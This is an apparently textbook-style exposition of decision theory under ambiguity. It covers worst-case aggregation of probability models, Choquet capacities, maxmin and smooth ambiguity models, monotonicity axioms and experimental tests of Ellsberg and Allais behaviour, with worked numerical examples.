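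Dominance relative to a capacity is a weaker reason to choose an act than dominance under an agreed probability, because a capacity reflects an attitude to ambiguity as well as beliefs. One measure in the urn's core gives blue a probability of 0.387 and yellow 0.28. Under that measure, H has the higher chance of paying $6 and dominates J, whereas J dominates H under the capacity. Someone who requires dominance under every measure in the core would leave H and J unranked.

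## The worst distribution over a set of probabilities

A person who holds several probability measures and must choose between acts like H and J needs a rule that ranks every pair of acts. The measures may come from experts who disagree, from rival statistical methods, or from the possible compositions of an urn. Each measure, or *model*, gives an act a candidate distribution. A cautious person may want to evaluate the act by its worst candidate, but the candidates' survival functions often cross, so none is the worst at every amount.

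We can still construct a worst distribution from the candidates. For every amount x, we take the lowest probability that any model gives to receiving more than x:

S(x) = inf P(X > x), where P runs over the models.

Every candidate dominates this distribution, and it is the best distribution with that property, because a survival function that never exceeds any candidate's cannot exceed the lowest of them. Van Oosten and Wang call it the *first-order infimum* of the candidates and use it as an example of an act-to-distribution mapping. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (Mao, Wang and Wu, 2022) studies the same construction for financial losses, where the worst distribution is the highest one. Translated to gains, its formula takes the lowest quantile at every level.

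Suppose an act pays $0, $1 and $2 in three states, and a person has two models of how likely the states are.

| Distribution | Probabilities of $0, $1, $2 | Chance of more than $0 | Chance of more than $1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1.00 |
| Second model | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | $1.00 |
| First-order infimum | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $0.70 |

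The infimum's probability of more than $0 comes from the first model, and its probability of more than $1 comes from the second. Both models give the act a mean of $1, but the infimum has a mean of $0.70.

### From models to a capacity

The *lower probability* of an event is the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. Lower probabilities form a capacity, and the Choquet mapping of that capacity uses the same formula as the first-order infimum.

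With infinitely many models, the two can differ at a jump. Suppose that under the nth model an act pays exactly 1/n dollars. The act is certain to pay more than $0 under every model, so this event has a lower probability of 1. But for any positive amount, there is a model under which the act cannot pay more than that amount, so the best distribution that every candidate dominates is "$0 for certain", which gives no chance of more than $0. The lower probability is not continuous here, because the events "more than 1/k dollars" grow towards "more than $0" as k rises, but each has a lower probability of 0. The equivalence therefore requires a continuous lower probability, which a finite set of models always has. Given continuity, the first-order infimum meets all three of Van Oosten and Wang's conditions on a mapping.

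### Taking the lowest value instead

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility*. The person computes each act's expected utility under every model in a set and ranks acts by the lowest of these values, without combining the models into one distribution.

Both approaches give the same result for bets on Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a person thinks the urn may hold anywhere from 20 to 40 blue balls. The lowest chances are 20/90 for blue and 50/90 for "red or yellow", below the known 30/90 for red and 60/90 for "blue or yellow", so the person makes Ellsberg's typical choices. The approaches agree because the candidate distributions of a bet differ only in the chance of winning, so the one with the lowest chance is the worst distribution.

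In the three-state example, someone who values money linearly scores the act at $1 under maxmin expected utility but at $0.70 under the first-order infimum. The infimum depends only on the lower probability of each event. States 1 and 3 each have a lower probability of 0.2, state 2 has 0, "1 or 3" has 0.4, and each of the other two pairs has 0.5. The measure (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) also satisfies these bounds, and it gives the act a mean of $0.70. Unlike both original models, it makes state 1 more likely than state 3. Lower bounds on event probabilities cannot specify that two events are equally likely when their common probability is unknown.

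If the person is sure that the two states are equally likely, the infimum is too cautious because it ignores that knowledge. Maxmin expected utility uses it but violates cumulative dominance. Compare the act with a roulette gamble that pays $0, $1 and $2 with known probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For every amount, the person is as willing to bet that the act will pay more than that amount as that the gamble will, so cumulative dominance requires indifference between the two. Under maxmin expected utility, however, the act is worth $1 and the gamble $0.70.

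As Mao and colleagues note, if an evaluation respects dominance, applying it to the worst distribution is at least as cautious as taking the worst case over the models. With finitely many models and a statistic, the two values are equal exactly when the worst distribution is one of the candidates, in which case it has the lowest value among them. Otherwise, every candidate strictly dominates it, so the statistic gives it a strictly lower value than any of them.

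This argument need not apply to quantiles, because a quantile can stay the same when one distribution strictly dominates another. In the example, q(0.4) is $0 under the first model and $1 under the second, while q(0.6) is $2 under the first and $1 under the second. The infimum has quantiles of $0 and $1 at these levels, the lower value in each case. Someone who cares about a single quantile therefore gets the same answer from both approaches. The two can differ for the mean, because it averages over all levels and the worst model can change from one level to the next.

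### When one model attains every bound

Finding the infimum of an act requires lower bounds only for the events in which the act pays more than a given amount, and these events are nested. The two approaches therefore agree if a single model attains all these bounds. When the capacity is supermodular, so that a state adds at least as much to an event as to any smaller event it contains, its core contains such a model.

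With finitely many states, we can construct the measure by ranking the states from highest payoff to lowest and giving each the amount it adds to the capacity of the states above it. In the example, state 3 gets 0.2, state 2 gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and state 1 gets the remaining 0.5. To check that this measure is in the core, we add any event's states one at a time in the same order. Each state's weight is what it adds to the capacity of all the states ranked above it. By supermodularity, this is at least what it adds to the capacity of only those in the event. Summing over the event's states shows that the event's total weight is at least its capacity.

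The lower probability in the example is supermodular, and its core is much larger than the original pair of models. The core contains every measure that gives state 1 and state 3 probabilities between 0.2 and 0.5, whether or not the two probabilities are equal. The act's mean under these measures ranges from $0.70 to $1.30. A person who takes the whole core as the set of models therefore values the act at $0.70 under maxmin expected utility too.

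Van Oosten and Wang extend this comparison beyond expected utility. They call a preference *distributionally robust* if it ranks acts by the lowest value of some statistic over a set of models that all respect the known probabilities. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which the statistic is expected utility. They prove that a preference applying a statistic after a Choquet mapping is distributionally robust exactly when its capacity is supermodular.

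One direction follows from the construction above. The core contains a model under which the act has its Choquet distribution. The act's distribution under every other model in the core dominates the Choquet distribution, so every statistic reaches its minimum at the Choquet distribution.

For the other direction, suppose a preference has both forms. Comparing the forms on gambles with known probabilities shows that they use the same certainty equivalents, and comparing them on bets shows that the capacity of every event is its lowest probability across the models. Now consider an act that pays $2 on an event A, $1 on the rest of a larger event B, and nothing elsewhere. The two forms value this act equally, and a statistic is strictly higher for a distribution that strictly dominates another, so some model must give the act its Choquet distribution. That model's probabilities for A and B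 both equal their capacities.

Such a model exists for any nested pair, including the intersection and union of any two events. Under it, the probabilities of the two events sum to the capacity of their union plus that of their intersection. Neither event's probability is below its capacity, so the capacities of the two events sum to no more than this total, which is the definition of supermodularity.

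### Exact capacities

A capacity is *exact* if, for every event, some measure in the core agrees with the capacity on that event. Every continuous supermodular capacity is exact, and every exact capacity has a non-empty core. Van Oosten and Wang prove that the Choquet mapping of a continuous capacity equals the first-order infimum over its core if and only if the capacity is exact.

The Choquet mapping can differ from the infimum over the core even when the core is non-empty. Suppose that each of three colours has a capacity of 0 and each pair of colours has a capacity of 0.6. Every measure in the core gives each colour at most 0.4, because the other two together must get at least 0.6. Each colour must then get at least 0.2 for every pair to reach 0.6. A bet on one colour has a winning probability of 0.2 under the infimum over the core, but 0 under the Choquet mapping.

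Exactness ensures that every bound has a model that attains it, but not that a single model attains several at once. For example, in Epstein and Zhang's four-colour urn, "red or blue" and "green or blue" each make up 50 of the 100 balls. So if b balls are blue, there are also b of the fourth colour, say yellow, and 50 − b each of red and green.

Suppose someone holds a $1 bet on "red or blue" and another on "green or blue". Together they pay $2 on blue, $1 on red or green, and nothing on yellow. Each bet has a known winning chance of 1/2, so the pair has a mean of $1 for every possible b. But the chance of receiving more than $1 falls to 0 when the urn has no blue balls, and the chance of receiving more than $0 falls to its minimum of 1/2 when the urn has 50 blue and 50 yellow balls. The first-order infimum is therefore an even chance of $0 or $1, with a mean of $0.50.

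The lower probability for this urn is exact, and its core contains only measures that satisfy the two known totals. The disagreement therefore persists when the person takes the whole core as the set of models. Someone who values money linearly and uses the infimum thinks each bet is worth $0.50 on its own and the pair is worth $0.50 in total. After buying one bet, they would pay nothing for the other, even though they know its chance of winning.

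Hartmann and Kauffeldt (2025), in *Binary Diversification Characterizes Exact Capacities*, give the first axioms for preferences that a Choquet integral with an exact capacity can represent. Their new axiom, *binary diversification*, reflects an inclination towards bets on events. They interpret this inclination as a specific type of ambiguity aversion. The axiom belongs to a family of diversification axioms, and they show that all the levels of this family correspond to capacities with a non-empty core, exact capacities and supermodular capacities.

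Van Oosten and Wang use the same idea to classify mappings. They compare the distribution of a mixture of acts with the distribution obtained by averaging the quantiles of its components, and check whether the mixture's distribution dominates the other in the second order. If it does whenever the mixture pays a sure amount, the core is non-empty. If it also does for mixtures with two payoffs, the capacity is exact, and if it does for all mixtures, the capacity is supermodular. A mixture of half of each bet on the four-colour urn has three payoffs. It is worth $0.25, while each whole bet is worth $0.50, and exactness allows this.

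### Combining models of financial losses

The Basel IV international banking rules require banks to evaluate portfolio losses under several stressed scenarios, including one based on data from the 2007 financial crisis. The usual cautious method computes a risk measure under each scenario and takes the highest value. Mao and colleagues instead use dominance to combine the scenarios into one worst distribution of losses, which a bank can use for simulation or with any other risk measure.

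This flexibility can greatly increase the measured risk. Suppose we know only that a loss has a mean of $0 and a standard deviation of $1. If the loss is normally distributed, its value-at-risk at the 95% level is about $1.64. The highest value-at-risk for any distribution with this mean and standard deviation is √19, or about $4.36. The combined distribution gives the same figure, because value-at-risk is a quantile.

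*Expected shortfall* is the average of the values-at-risk at all levels above a given one. At the 95% level, its worst case over the same distributions is again about $4.36. But Mao and colleagues' formula for the combined distribution gives about $8.87, because that distribution takes its worst quantile at each level from a different candidate.

They recommend second-order dominance as the default in most applications. Combining models this way gives an expected shortfall of $4.36 here, the same as the worst case. They prove that the two always agree for expected shortfall when the set of candidate distributions has a common upper bound in the second order and contains all mixtures of its members. They also study risk measures that rise by a dollar when every loss does, double when every loss doubles, and meet a one-sided continuity condition. They show that value-at-risk is the only kind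 of these measures that always agrees with the worst case when we combine finitely many models and all their mixtures by first-order dominance. Expected shortfall is the only kind that does so under second-order dominance.

Second-order dominance would also remove the loss of value in the three-state example. The first model's distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the second's, so it is the worst under second-order dominance, and its mean is $1. But this mapping fails the rescaling condition. If we raise the $2 payoff to $10, the best distribution that both candidates second-order dominate pays $0, $2 and $10 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even though the act no longer pays $2 in any state.

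Mao and colleagues tested their method on the daily losses of 20 stocks from January 2019 to August 2021. For Apple's stock, they combined the historical distribution with fitted normal, logistic and t-distributions. The normal model had the highest quantiles between the 95% and 96.85% levels, so the combined distribution gave the same average loss as the normal model from the 95% level up to any level in that range. For expected shortfall, which includes the extreme tail, the combined distribution always gave a higher figure than any single model.

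In a second test, they chose a portfolio of the 20 stocks by second-order dominance, allowing for every distribution within a small distance of a t-distribution fitted to the previous 350 trading days. They updated the portfolio daily for about 300 days from mid-2020. It earned 32.0% or 33.8% a year, depending on the assumed aversion to risk, compared with 30.8% or 32.8% for the ordinary worst-case method and 29.5% for Harry Markowitz's method of minimising variance.

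This is weak evidence for combining models first. The two cautious methods minimise nearly the same formula, differing only in the size of one small penalty, and the test covers a single period in which every method earned at least 25% a year. The portfolios also did not use the first-order infimum, so the test provides no evidence about it.

### Several models but one probability

A person who uses several models may still rank acts by their distributions under a single probability, and is then called probabilistically sophisticated. Massimo Marinacci showed in 2002 that if the models all agree on the probability of at least one event, and this probability is strictly between 0 and 1, someone who maximises maxmin expected utility is probabilistically sophisticated exactly when they maximise ordinary expected utility (as restated by Grant and Kajii in *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple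 Priors*, 2005).

Suppose the person ranks acts by their outcome distributions under a measure P, and that the models all assign the same probability to event E.

1. Let A be any event to which P gives the same probability as E. The person is indifferent between betting on A and on E, and between betting against A and against E. The lowest probabilities of A and of its complement are therefore the same as those of E and its complement, so the models must agree on A too, and give it the same probability as E.

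2. Take two small non-overlapping events that are equally likely under P. We can add either of them to a third event to form an event as likely as E. By the first step, each model gives the two combined events the same probability, so it also gives the two small events the same probability.

3. If we split the states into n equally likely events under P, every model must give each of them a probability of 1/n. As n grows, this fixes the probability of every event, so every model equals P.

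The argument works only if P is fine enough to split events in this way, as Savage's measure is. Marinacci regarded his condition as mild because it requires only one properly unambiguous event. He concluded that someone who uses maxmin expected utility to allow Ellsberg's choices cannot also use probabilistic sophistication to allow Allais's choices, even on the unambiguous events.

Grant and Kajii dropped the condition and found a larger class of preferences. The simplest examples use rank-dependent utility with a convex w. Applying a convex w to a probability measure gives a supermodular capacity, so the person's evaluation equals the lowest expected utility over the core of that capacity. The person who cubed the survival function and made Allais's choices is therefore also a maxmin expected-utility maximiser. Their set contains every probability measure that gives each event at least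 the cube of its original probability. For a fair coin, the probability of heads ranges from 1/8 to 7/8 across the set.

Grant and Kajii also describe a two-parameter family. The person ignores the best fraction γ of an act's outcomes, computes the expected utility of the rest, and then averages it with the utility of the worst outcome, which gets weight ε. When γ is 0, this corresponds to the *ε-contamination* model, which economists already used in applications. If ε is 0.1, the person's models are all the mixtures that put weight 0.9 on P and 0.1 on any other measure. An event with probability 0.5 under P may then have any probability from 0.45 to 0.55, so Marinacci's condition fails.

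This person can make Allais's choices, K over L and N over M. Let the utility of $5 million be 1, that of $1 million 0.8 and that of nothing 0. Lottery K, a sure $1 million, scores 0.8, while L scores 0.9 × (0.89 × 0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.73. N scores 0.09 and M about 0.079. The 0.1 weight on the worst outcome lowers L's score but not K's, because K's worst outcome is still $1 million. Grant and Kajii show that the two-parameter family generates the whole class of preferences that combine maxmin expected utility with probabilistic sophistication.

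Whether these people dislike ambiguity depends on how we define ambiguity aversion. They choose like someone who is sure of P and distorts its probabilities, so they never make Ellsberg's choices. Grant and Kajii argue that Marinacci's condition seems harmless only if we already accept that the set of models represents the ambiguity a person perceives, separately from their tastes. They note that economists still disagree about the right definition, and they leave that question open.

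The condition is hard to avoid when people also face gambles with known odds. If every model assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of a roulette wheel, maxmin expected utility reduces to expected utility for bets on the wheel, which rules out Allais's choices there. A distributionally robust preference can allow both patterns if it uses several models for the urn and rank-dependent utility as its statistic.

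## Acts whose prizes are lotteries

A person who faces an urn and a roulette wheel can make bets that depend on both. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed a setting for such bets, in which each state yields a lottery with known odds instead of a sum of money. They called the draw of the state a *horse lottery* and the gamble that follows it a *roulette lottery*. An ordinary act is the special case in which each state's lottery always pays the same amount.

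This setting makes it easy to mix acts, because we can mix their lotteries within each state. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. An equal mixture of a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black gives an even chance of $100 whichever colour is drawn, so the mixture has known odds although neither bet does. Schmeidler defined ambiguity aversion as a preference for such mixtures, and he and Gilboa developed the Choquet and maxmin models in this setting.

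### Two monotonicity axioms

Most of these models assume an axiom, which we call *statewise monotonicity*. If a person likes one act's lottery at least as much as another's in every state, they must like the first act at least as much overall. A weaker axiom, *dominance monotonicity*, requires this only when the first act's lottery first-order stochastically dominates the other's in every state. The acts below show the difference.

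| Act | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|
| U | $45 for certain | $45 for certain |
| V | $45 for certain | An even chance of $100 or nothing |

Neither prize on black dominates the other, because the sure $45 is more likely to exceed $40 and the coin toss is more likely to exceed $50. If the person prefers the toss, statewise monotonicity requires them to like V at least as much as U, but dominance monotonicity allows them to prefer either.

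Anyone who respects first-order dominance and satisfies statewise monotonicity also satisfies the weaker axiom, because they like a dominating lottery at least as much as the one it dominates. With only two possible prizes, the axioms coincide, since the lottery with the higher chance of the better prize always dominates.

Cheridito, Delbaen and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic order-monotone uncertainty-averse preferences*, object that statewise monotonicity assumes more than a preference for more over less. Suppose someone prefers $45 on red to the coin toss on red when black pays nothing. They must then prefer a sure $45 to the toss itself, since otherwise the axiom would contradict their first preference. The axiom then implies that they like $45 on red at least as much as the toss on red, whatever black pays. This is a weak form of Savage's sure-thing principle.

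The axiom also requires the ranking of lotteries to be the same in every state. A person might reasonably want safe money in a recession and a gamble in a boom, which dominance monotonicity permits.

### Combining the lotteries before valuing them

*A dual approach to ambiguity aversion* (Bommier, 2017) replaces statewise monotonicity with dominance monotonicity. In the resulting model, a person first combines the lotteries of the different states into a single distribution, which Bommier calls "equivalent unambiguous beliefs", and then evaluates that distribution as they would any known risk. Van Oosten and Wang call this order "aggregate then evaluate".

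Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, write out the version of the model that uses a capacity ν. If pₛ(x) is the chance of receiving more than x in state s, the combined survival function is a Choquet integral over the states:

S(x) = ∫ pₛ(x) dν(s).

If the chance of exceeding x rises in every state, so does S(x), which is why the model respects dominance monotonicity.

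Suppose red and black each have a capacity of 0.4. For each amount, the integral gives a weight of 0.4 to the colour with the higher chance of exceeding it and 0.6 to the other colour. Act V then has the following combined chances.

| Amount | Chance on red | Chance on black | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| More than $45 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The combined distribution pays $0 with probability 0.3, $45 with probability 0.5 and $100 with probability 0.2, so its mean is $42.50. A person who values money linearly therefore prefers U, a sure $45, to V, even though they value the coin toss at $50 and so prefer it to $45. This violates statewise monotonicity but not the weaker axiom. V has a low value because the chance of getting anything is lower on black, the chance of getting more than $45 is lower on red, and the person gives the extra weight to the worse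 colour each time.

Schmeidler's model first assigns a value to each lottery. With linear utility, V is worth $45 on red and $50 on black. Red is the worse colour and gets a weight of 0.6, so V is worth 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 50, or $47. With square-root utility, the toss is worth the same as a sure $25, so black becomes the worse colour and its weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The weights on the colours therefore depend on the person's attitude to risk.

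In Bommier's model, someone with square-root utility uses the same combined distribution as someone with linear utility. Only the certainty equivalent differs: it is $42.50 with linear utility and $28.67 with square-root utility. Bommier therefore attributes uncertainty aversion to how a person processes information and risk aversion to how they evaluate the combined distribution. The capacity determines how information is processed, and the resulting distribution can be evaluated using any preference over known risks, including rank-dependent utility.

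Monet and Vergopoulos prove that the models of Schmeidler and Bommier give the same value when dominance ranks the lotteries of the different states. One colour is then worse at every amount and for every attitude to risk. They also show that the capacity version of Bommier's model is a Choquet mapping on the combined states of urn and wheel, where the capacity of an event is the Choquet integral of its chances on red and on black.

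Bommier applies the model to portfolio choice, and an earlier version, Bommier (2014), applied it to saving. The model is convenient for investors, as a simple case shows. Suppose an investor with wealth W buys an amount a of a stock with return R. Final wealth exceeds x exactly when R exceeds (x − W)/a, so the investor can combine the possible return distributions once, whatever the size of the purchase, and then solve an ordinary portfolio problem with the result.

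Selling the stock short requires a second distribution, because the state that is worse for a buyer is better for a short seller. Suppose the stock gains or loses $10, with a 70% chance of a gain in a strong economy and 35% in a weak one, and that each state again has a capacity of 0.4. A buyer's combined chance of making money is 0.49 and a short seller's is 0.44, so an investor who dislikes risk neither buys the stock nor sells it short.

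### Allais and Ellsberg together

Cheridito and colleagues combine dominance monotonicity with the principle that averages are better than extremes. Formally, if a person likes two acts at least as much as a third, they must like every mixture of the two at least as much as the third. Together with completeness, transitivity and a one-sided continuity condition, these axioms hold exactly when the value of an act f has the form

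V(f) = inf A(u, Σₛ E[uₛ(f(s))]).

Here u is a list of utility functions, one for each state, all nondecreasing in money. We add up the expected utilities of the states' lotteries, apply a function A that is nondecreasing in the sum, and take the lowest result over all the lists. Replacing a state's lottery with one that first-order dominates it cannot lower any of the sums, so it cannot lower the act's value.

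A simple case of this formula produces Allais's choices. The person computes a lottery's expected utility under two utility functions and keeps the lower figure. One function equals the dollar amount. The other assigns 100,000 to $0, 1,000,000 to $1 million and 1,050,000 to $5 million.

| Lottery | First function | Second function | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| K: $1 million for certain | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
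| L: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million | 1,390,000 | 996,000 | 996,000 |
| M: 11% chance of $1 million | 110,000 | 199,000 | 110,000 |
| N: 10% chance of $5 million | 500,000 | 195,000 | 195,000 |

The person prefers K to L and N to M. If they also judge each act by its lowest value across several probability distributions over an urn's colours, they make Ellsberg's choices too.

This model generally mixes attitudes to risk and ambiguity, unlike Bommier's. Cheridito and colleagues separate them by adding a weak sure-thing principle, which lets the person find a certainty equivalent within each state and then combine these across states. The rule for finding the certainty equivalent may still differ between states.

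### Whether the urn or the coin comes first

In Anscombe and Aumann's setting, the urn is resolved before the wheel. To see what depends on this order, Monet and Vergopoulos consider bets on an urn and a fair coin. The table gives the values of four such bets for a person with linear utility and a capacity of 0.4 for each colour.

| Bet | Red, heads | Red, tails | Black, heads | Black, tails | Schmeidler | Bommier | Coin first |
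|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Red | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Diagonal | $10 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Adjusted diagonal | $10 | $0 | $1 | $9 | $5.00 | $4.90 | $4.10 |

The diagonal bet wins on red with heads and on black with tails. If we draw the ball first, we face a fair coin toss whichever colour we see, so the diagonal bet looks just like the bet on heads. In Anscombe and Aumann's setting the two bets are the same act, because both give the same lottery on each colour. If we toss the coin first, we face a bet on red after heads or a bet on black after tails. Both are ambiguous, and the diagonal bet is worth no more than a bet on a colour.

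Monet and Vergopoulos axiomatise a model for the second order. The person takes a Choquet integral over the colours separately for heads and for tails, then averages the two using the coin's probabilities. This makes the person more averse to ambiguity than Schmeidler's or Bommier's model with the same capacity does, because they face the ambiguity again after each result of the coin.

State-by-state reasoning in both orders is incompatible with ambiguity aversion. Reasoning by colour makes the diagonal bet as good as the bet on heads, and reasoning by coin makes it as good as the bet on red. By transitivity, the bets on heads and red are then equally good, which rules out Ellsberg's choices. Monet and Vergopoulos think that the right order depends on the application, and that the choice is subjective when nobody has specified an order.

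The evidence is mixed on whether people value the hedge a coin flip offers. In *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, Dominiak and Schnedler (2009) found no positive link between being uncertainty-averse and liking random mixtures of bets, and some of their uncertainty-averse subjects disliked such mixtures.

The issue also affects experiments, where economists often ask for several choices and pay for one at random. A subject who reasons by colour can use this random selection as a hedge and so appear indifferent to ambiguity. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as a single problem in this way. Under the coin-first model the hedge has no value, so subjects have no reason to misreport their preferences.

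### Better bets and smaller shares

Statewise monotonicity requires that improving an act never make it less preferred, but it does not require a person who is mixing the act with another to then choose more of it. Ghili and Klibanoff (2018), in *Ellsberg behavior*, propose a further condition for such mixtures, which they call *Monotonicity in Mixtures*. If a person wants to shift weight from act g towards act f, they must still want to do so after f improves in some states and worsens in none. Every subjective expected-utility maximiser satisfies this condition.

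Someone who uses maxmin expected utility might think that between 30% and 70% of the balls are red. One bet gives a 50% chance of $100 if the ball is red, and another gives the same chance if it is black. The person's favourite mixture puts half the weight on each bet, which makes the chance of winning 25% on either colour. If the bet on red is improved so that it pays $100 for certain when the ball is red, the person lowers its weight from 1/2 to 1/3, which makes the chance of winning equal on both colours again.

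Ghili and Klibanoff prove that a maxmin preference satisfies their condition only if it has a single probability measure, which rules out Ellsberg's choices. They find that the condition also conflicts with those choices in Choquet expected utility and several other models when the person's indifference curves have a kink. At a kink, the person cares so much about equalising payoffs across colours that a change in terms does not lead them to accept unequal ones. The smooth ambiguity model, which need not have kinks, can satisfy the condition and still produce Ellsberg's choices if ambiguity aversion is not too strong.

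Adopting dominance monotonicity does not remove the conflict. Because the example has only two prizes, the capacity version of Bommier's model, with a capacity of 0.3 for each colour, evaluates each mixture in the same way as before, and the optimal weight is again 1/3.

In Sarah Auster's work on trade, which Ghili and Klibanoff discuss, a buyer who doesn't know a good's quality randomizes between a price that every seller accepts and a lower one that only sellers of low-quality goods accept. When high quality becomes more valuable to a maxmin buyer, the buyer may offer the higher price less often.

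### Experiments on monotonicity

Florian Schneider and Martin Schonger tested statewise monotonicity with a version of Allais's problem, and the same logic applies to the $45 prize. Many people would take a sure $45 over a coin toss for $100. But if they can win only when the ball is red, the $45 is no longer certain, and they may prefer the coin toss on red instead. This switch violates statewise monotonicity but not dominance monotonicity.

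*An Experimental Test of the Anscombe–Aumann Monotonicity Axiom* reports three studies. The first found frequent and systematic violations of the axiom in the laboratory. The second found them again among online workers, using a natural rather than an artificial source of uncertainty. The third suggested that the special attraction of certainty plays a major role in the violations. In their working paper, Schneider and Schonger (2015) reported that the most common choice pattern violated the axiom in both samples, American online workers and European students, and that violations were about as common as those of the independence axiom.

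Chen and Schonger used a more direct test in *Testing Axiomatizations of Ambiguity Aversion*. They measured each subject's certainty equivalent for a lottery, then offered the subject a choice between two ambiguous acts that differed only in whether one state gave the lottery or its certainty equivalent. Statewise monotonicity and four leading theories of ambiguity aversion all require indifference between the two acts. Three experiments gave evidence against indifference.

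These results do not contradict dominance monotonicity, but Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, found choices that do. They showed 27 subjects one urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, and another with 100 green or yellow balls in unknown proportion. Each subject could bet $10 on white, green or yellow. Before the bet took effect, the experimenters drew two balls with replacement from the unknown urn, and subjects had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible pair of colours.

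When a pair has one ball of each colour, green then yellow is exactly as likely as yellow then green, whatever the urn contains. In these cases, someone who bets on green after one order and on yellow after the other therefore wins half the time, while someone who bets on white after both wins 49% of the time. Of the 27 subjects, 17 chose white after both. In all, 18 subjects (67%, 95% confidence interval 46% to 83%) chose a plan that another plan beats for every composition of the urn except possibly the extreme ones. Because there are only two prizes, the better plan's lottery also first-order dominates the chosen plan's, so the choices are evidence against both axioms.

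The sample is small and the task is harder than Ellsberg's, so some subjects may have been confused. Kuzmics and colleagues reply that the choices seem to have the same source as those in Ellsberg's task. Of the 17 who chose white after both mixed pairs, 15 said they would also have bet on white without the extra draws, compared with 2 of the 9 whose plans fitted subjective expected utility.

The order in which subjects imagine the uncertainty being resolved may also explain these choices. A subject who imagines that the two balls have already been drawn compares a 49% chance with an ambiguous bet, and chooses white each time. Someone who reasons coin-first would choose the same way, with the order of the colours serving as the coin.

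### The case for each axiom

The main argument for statewise monotonicity is that a person who violates it can foresee changing their mind. The person with linear utility who values V at $42.50 and U at $45 would pay $2 to exchange V for U, and would then lose money whichever color the ball is. If it is black, they would pay another $4 to exchange their $45 for the coin toss, which they value at $50, so they would have paid $6 for a toss that V would have given them for free. If it is red, they would have paid $2 for the $45 that V would have given them.

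The person can avoid this by making the first exchange and refusing the second. They then have a sure $43, which they prefer to V. But they must stick to this plan after a black ball, when they would rather have the toss. Whether sticking to it is reasonable depends on whether they should treat what remains after the draw as a new problem. The argument for statewise monotonicity assumes that they should.

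Dominance monotonicity needs no such assumption about how a person ranks lotteries within a state. People with any attitude to risk can accept it, including those who make Allais's choices. But the axiom places little restriction on how pairs like U and V are ranked, so both Bommier and Cheridito et al. need further axioms to obtain a usable model.

Both axioms still compare acts one colour at a time. For each colour, the diagonal bet and the bet on heads give identical lotteries, which dominate each other, so each axiom makes the two bets equally good. Someone who finds the diagonal bet ambiguous must reject dominance monotonicity too, or describe the coin as part of the state.

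## Combining several probability models before or after evaluation

A person who considers several probability models may find some more plausible than others. If the person can give each model a weight, with the weights summing to 1, these weights form a probability distribution over probability distributions, called a *second-order model*. Worst-case rules such as maxmin expected utility do not use these weights.

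Van Oosten and Wang distinguish two ways to use several models. In *evaluate-then-aggregate* theories, the person values the act under each model and then combines the values. In *aggregate-then-evaluate* theories, the person combines the act's possible distributions into a single distribution and then values it.

With Ellsberg's urn, someone who evaluates bet B before aggregating must work out 61 values, one for each possible number of blue balls, and then merge them into one. Someone who aggregates first needs only a winning chance for blue, such as 0.25. Van Oosten and Wang think aggregating first is simpler and more natural, but they don't claim to know which procedure better describes how people think.

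For a bet with one prize, we can always reconcile the two orders, because any value between the lowest and highest of the 61 values is the value of the bet at some winning chance. With three payoffs, the orders can lead to different answers. In the earlier example, an act pays $0, $1 and $2 with probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 under one model and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 under another. Someone who values acts by their expected payoff gets $1 under both models if they evaluate first, but may get less if they aggregate first, as happens with the first-order infimum.

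### The smooth ambiguity model

The leading evaluate-then-aggregate theory that uses weights comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. It values an act X at

V(X) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(X)] ) ].

The inner expectation is the act's expected utility under a single model π, with utility function u. An increasing function φ transforms the expected utility under each model, and the outer expectation averages the results using the weights μ.

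Suppose every bet on the urn pays $6, the person's utility equals the dollar amount, all 61 compositions have equal weight, and φ is the square root. With b blue balls, the bet on blue has an expected payoff of b/15 dollars, which runs from $0 to $4 and averages $2. The square roots of these expected payoffs average about 1.327, and squaring that gives the bet's value, $1.76. A bet on red has an expected payoff of $2 under every composition, so it is worth exactly $2. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth $3.91, and a bet on "blue or yellow" is worth $4. The person therefore prefers red to blue and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", which are the typical choices in Ellsberg's experiment.

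Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions.

1. The person maximises expected utility when choosing between lotteries with known odds. These choices reveal u.

2. The person also maximises expected utility when betting on which model is right, possibly with a different utility function v. These bets, which Klibanoff and colleagues call *second-order acts*, reveal μ and v.

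3. The person values an ordinary act like a second-order act that pays, for each model, the act's certainty equivalent under that model.

The function φ converts the utility function u into v, so that φ(u(x)) = v(x). It is concave when v is more concave than u, meaning the person is more averse to uncertainty about the model than to known risks. For example, a manager may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but treat that chance more cautiously than a 20% chance in a lottery.

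If φ is a straight line, the two expectations reduce to one, and the person maximises expected utility under the *averaged model*, which gives each event its weighted average probability. Blue then has probability 1/3, and the person no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. If instead φ(x) = −e^(−αx), the bet on blue is worth $1.67 when α is 0.5, $0.57 when α is 5 and $0.08 when α is 50. As α rises, the bet's value approaches $0, which is the lowest of the 61 values and therefore the maxmin value.

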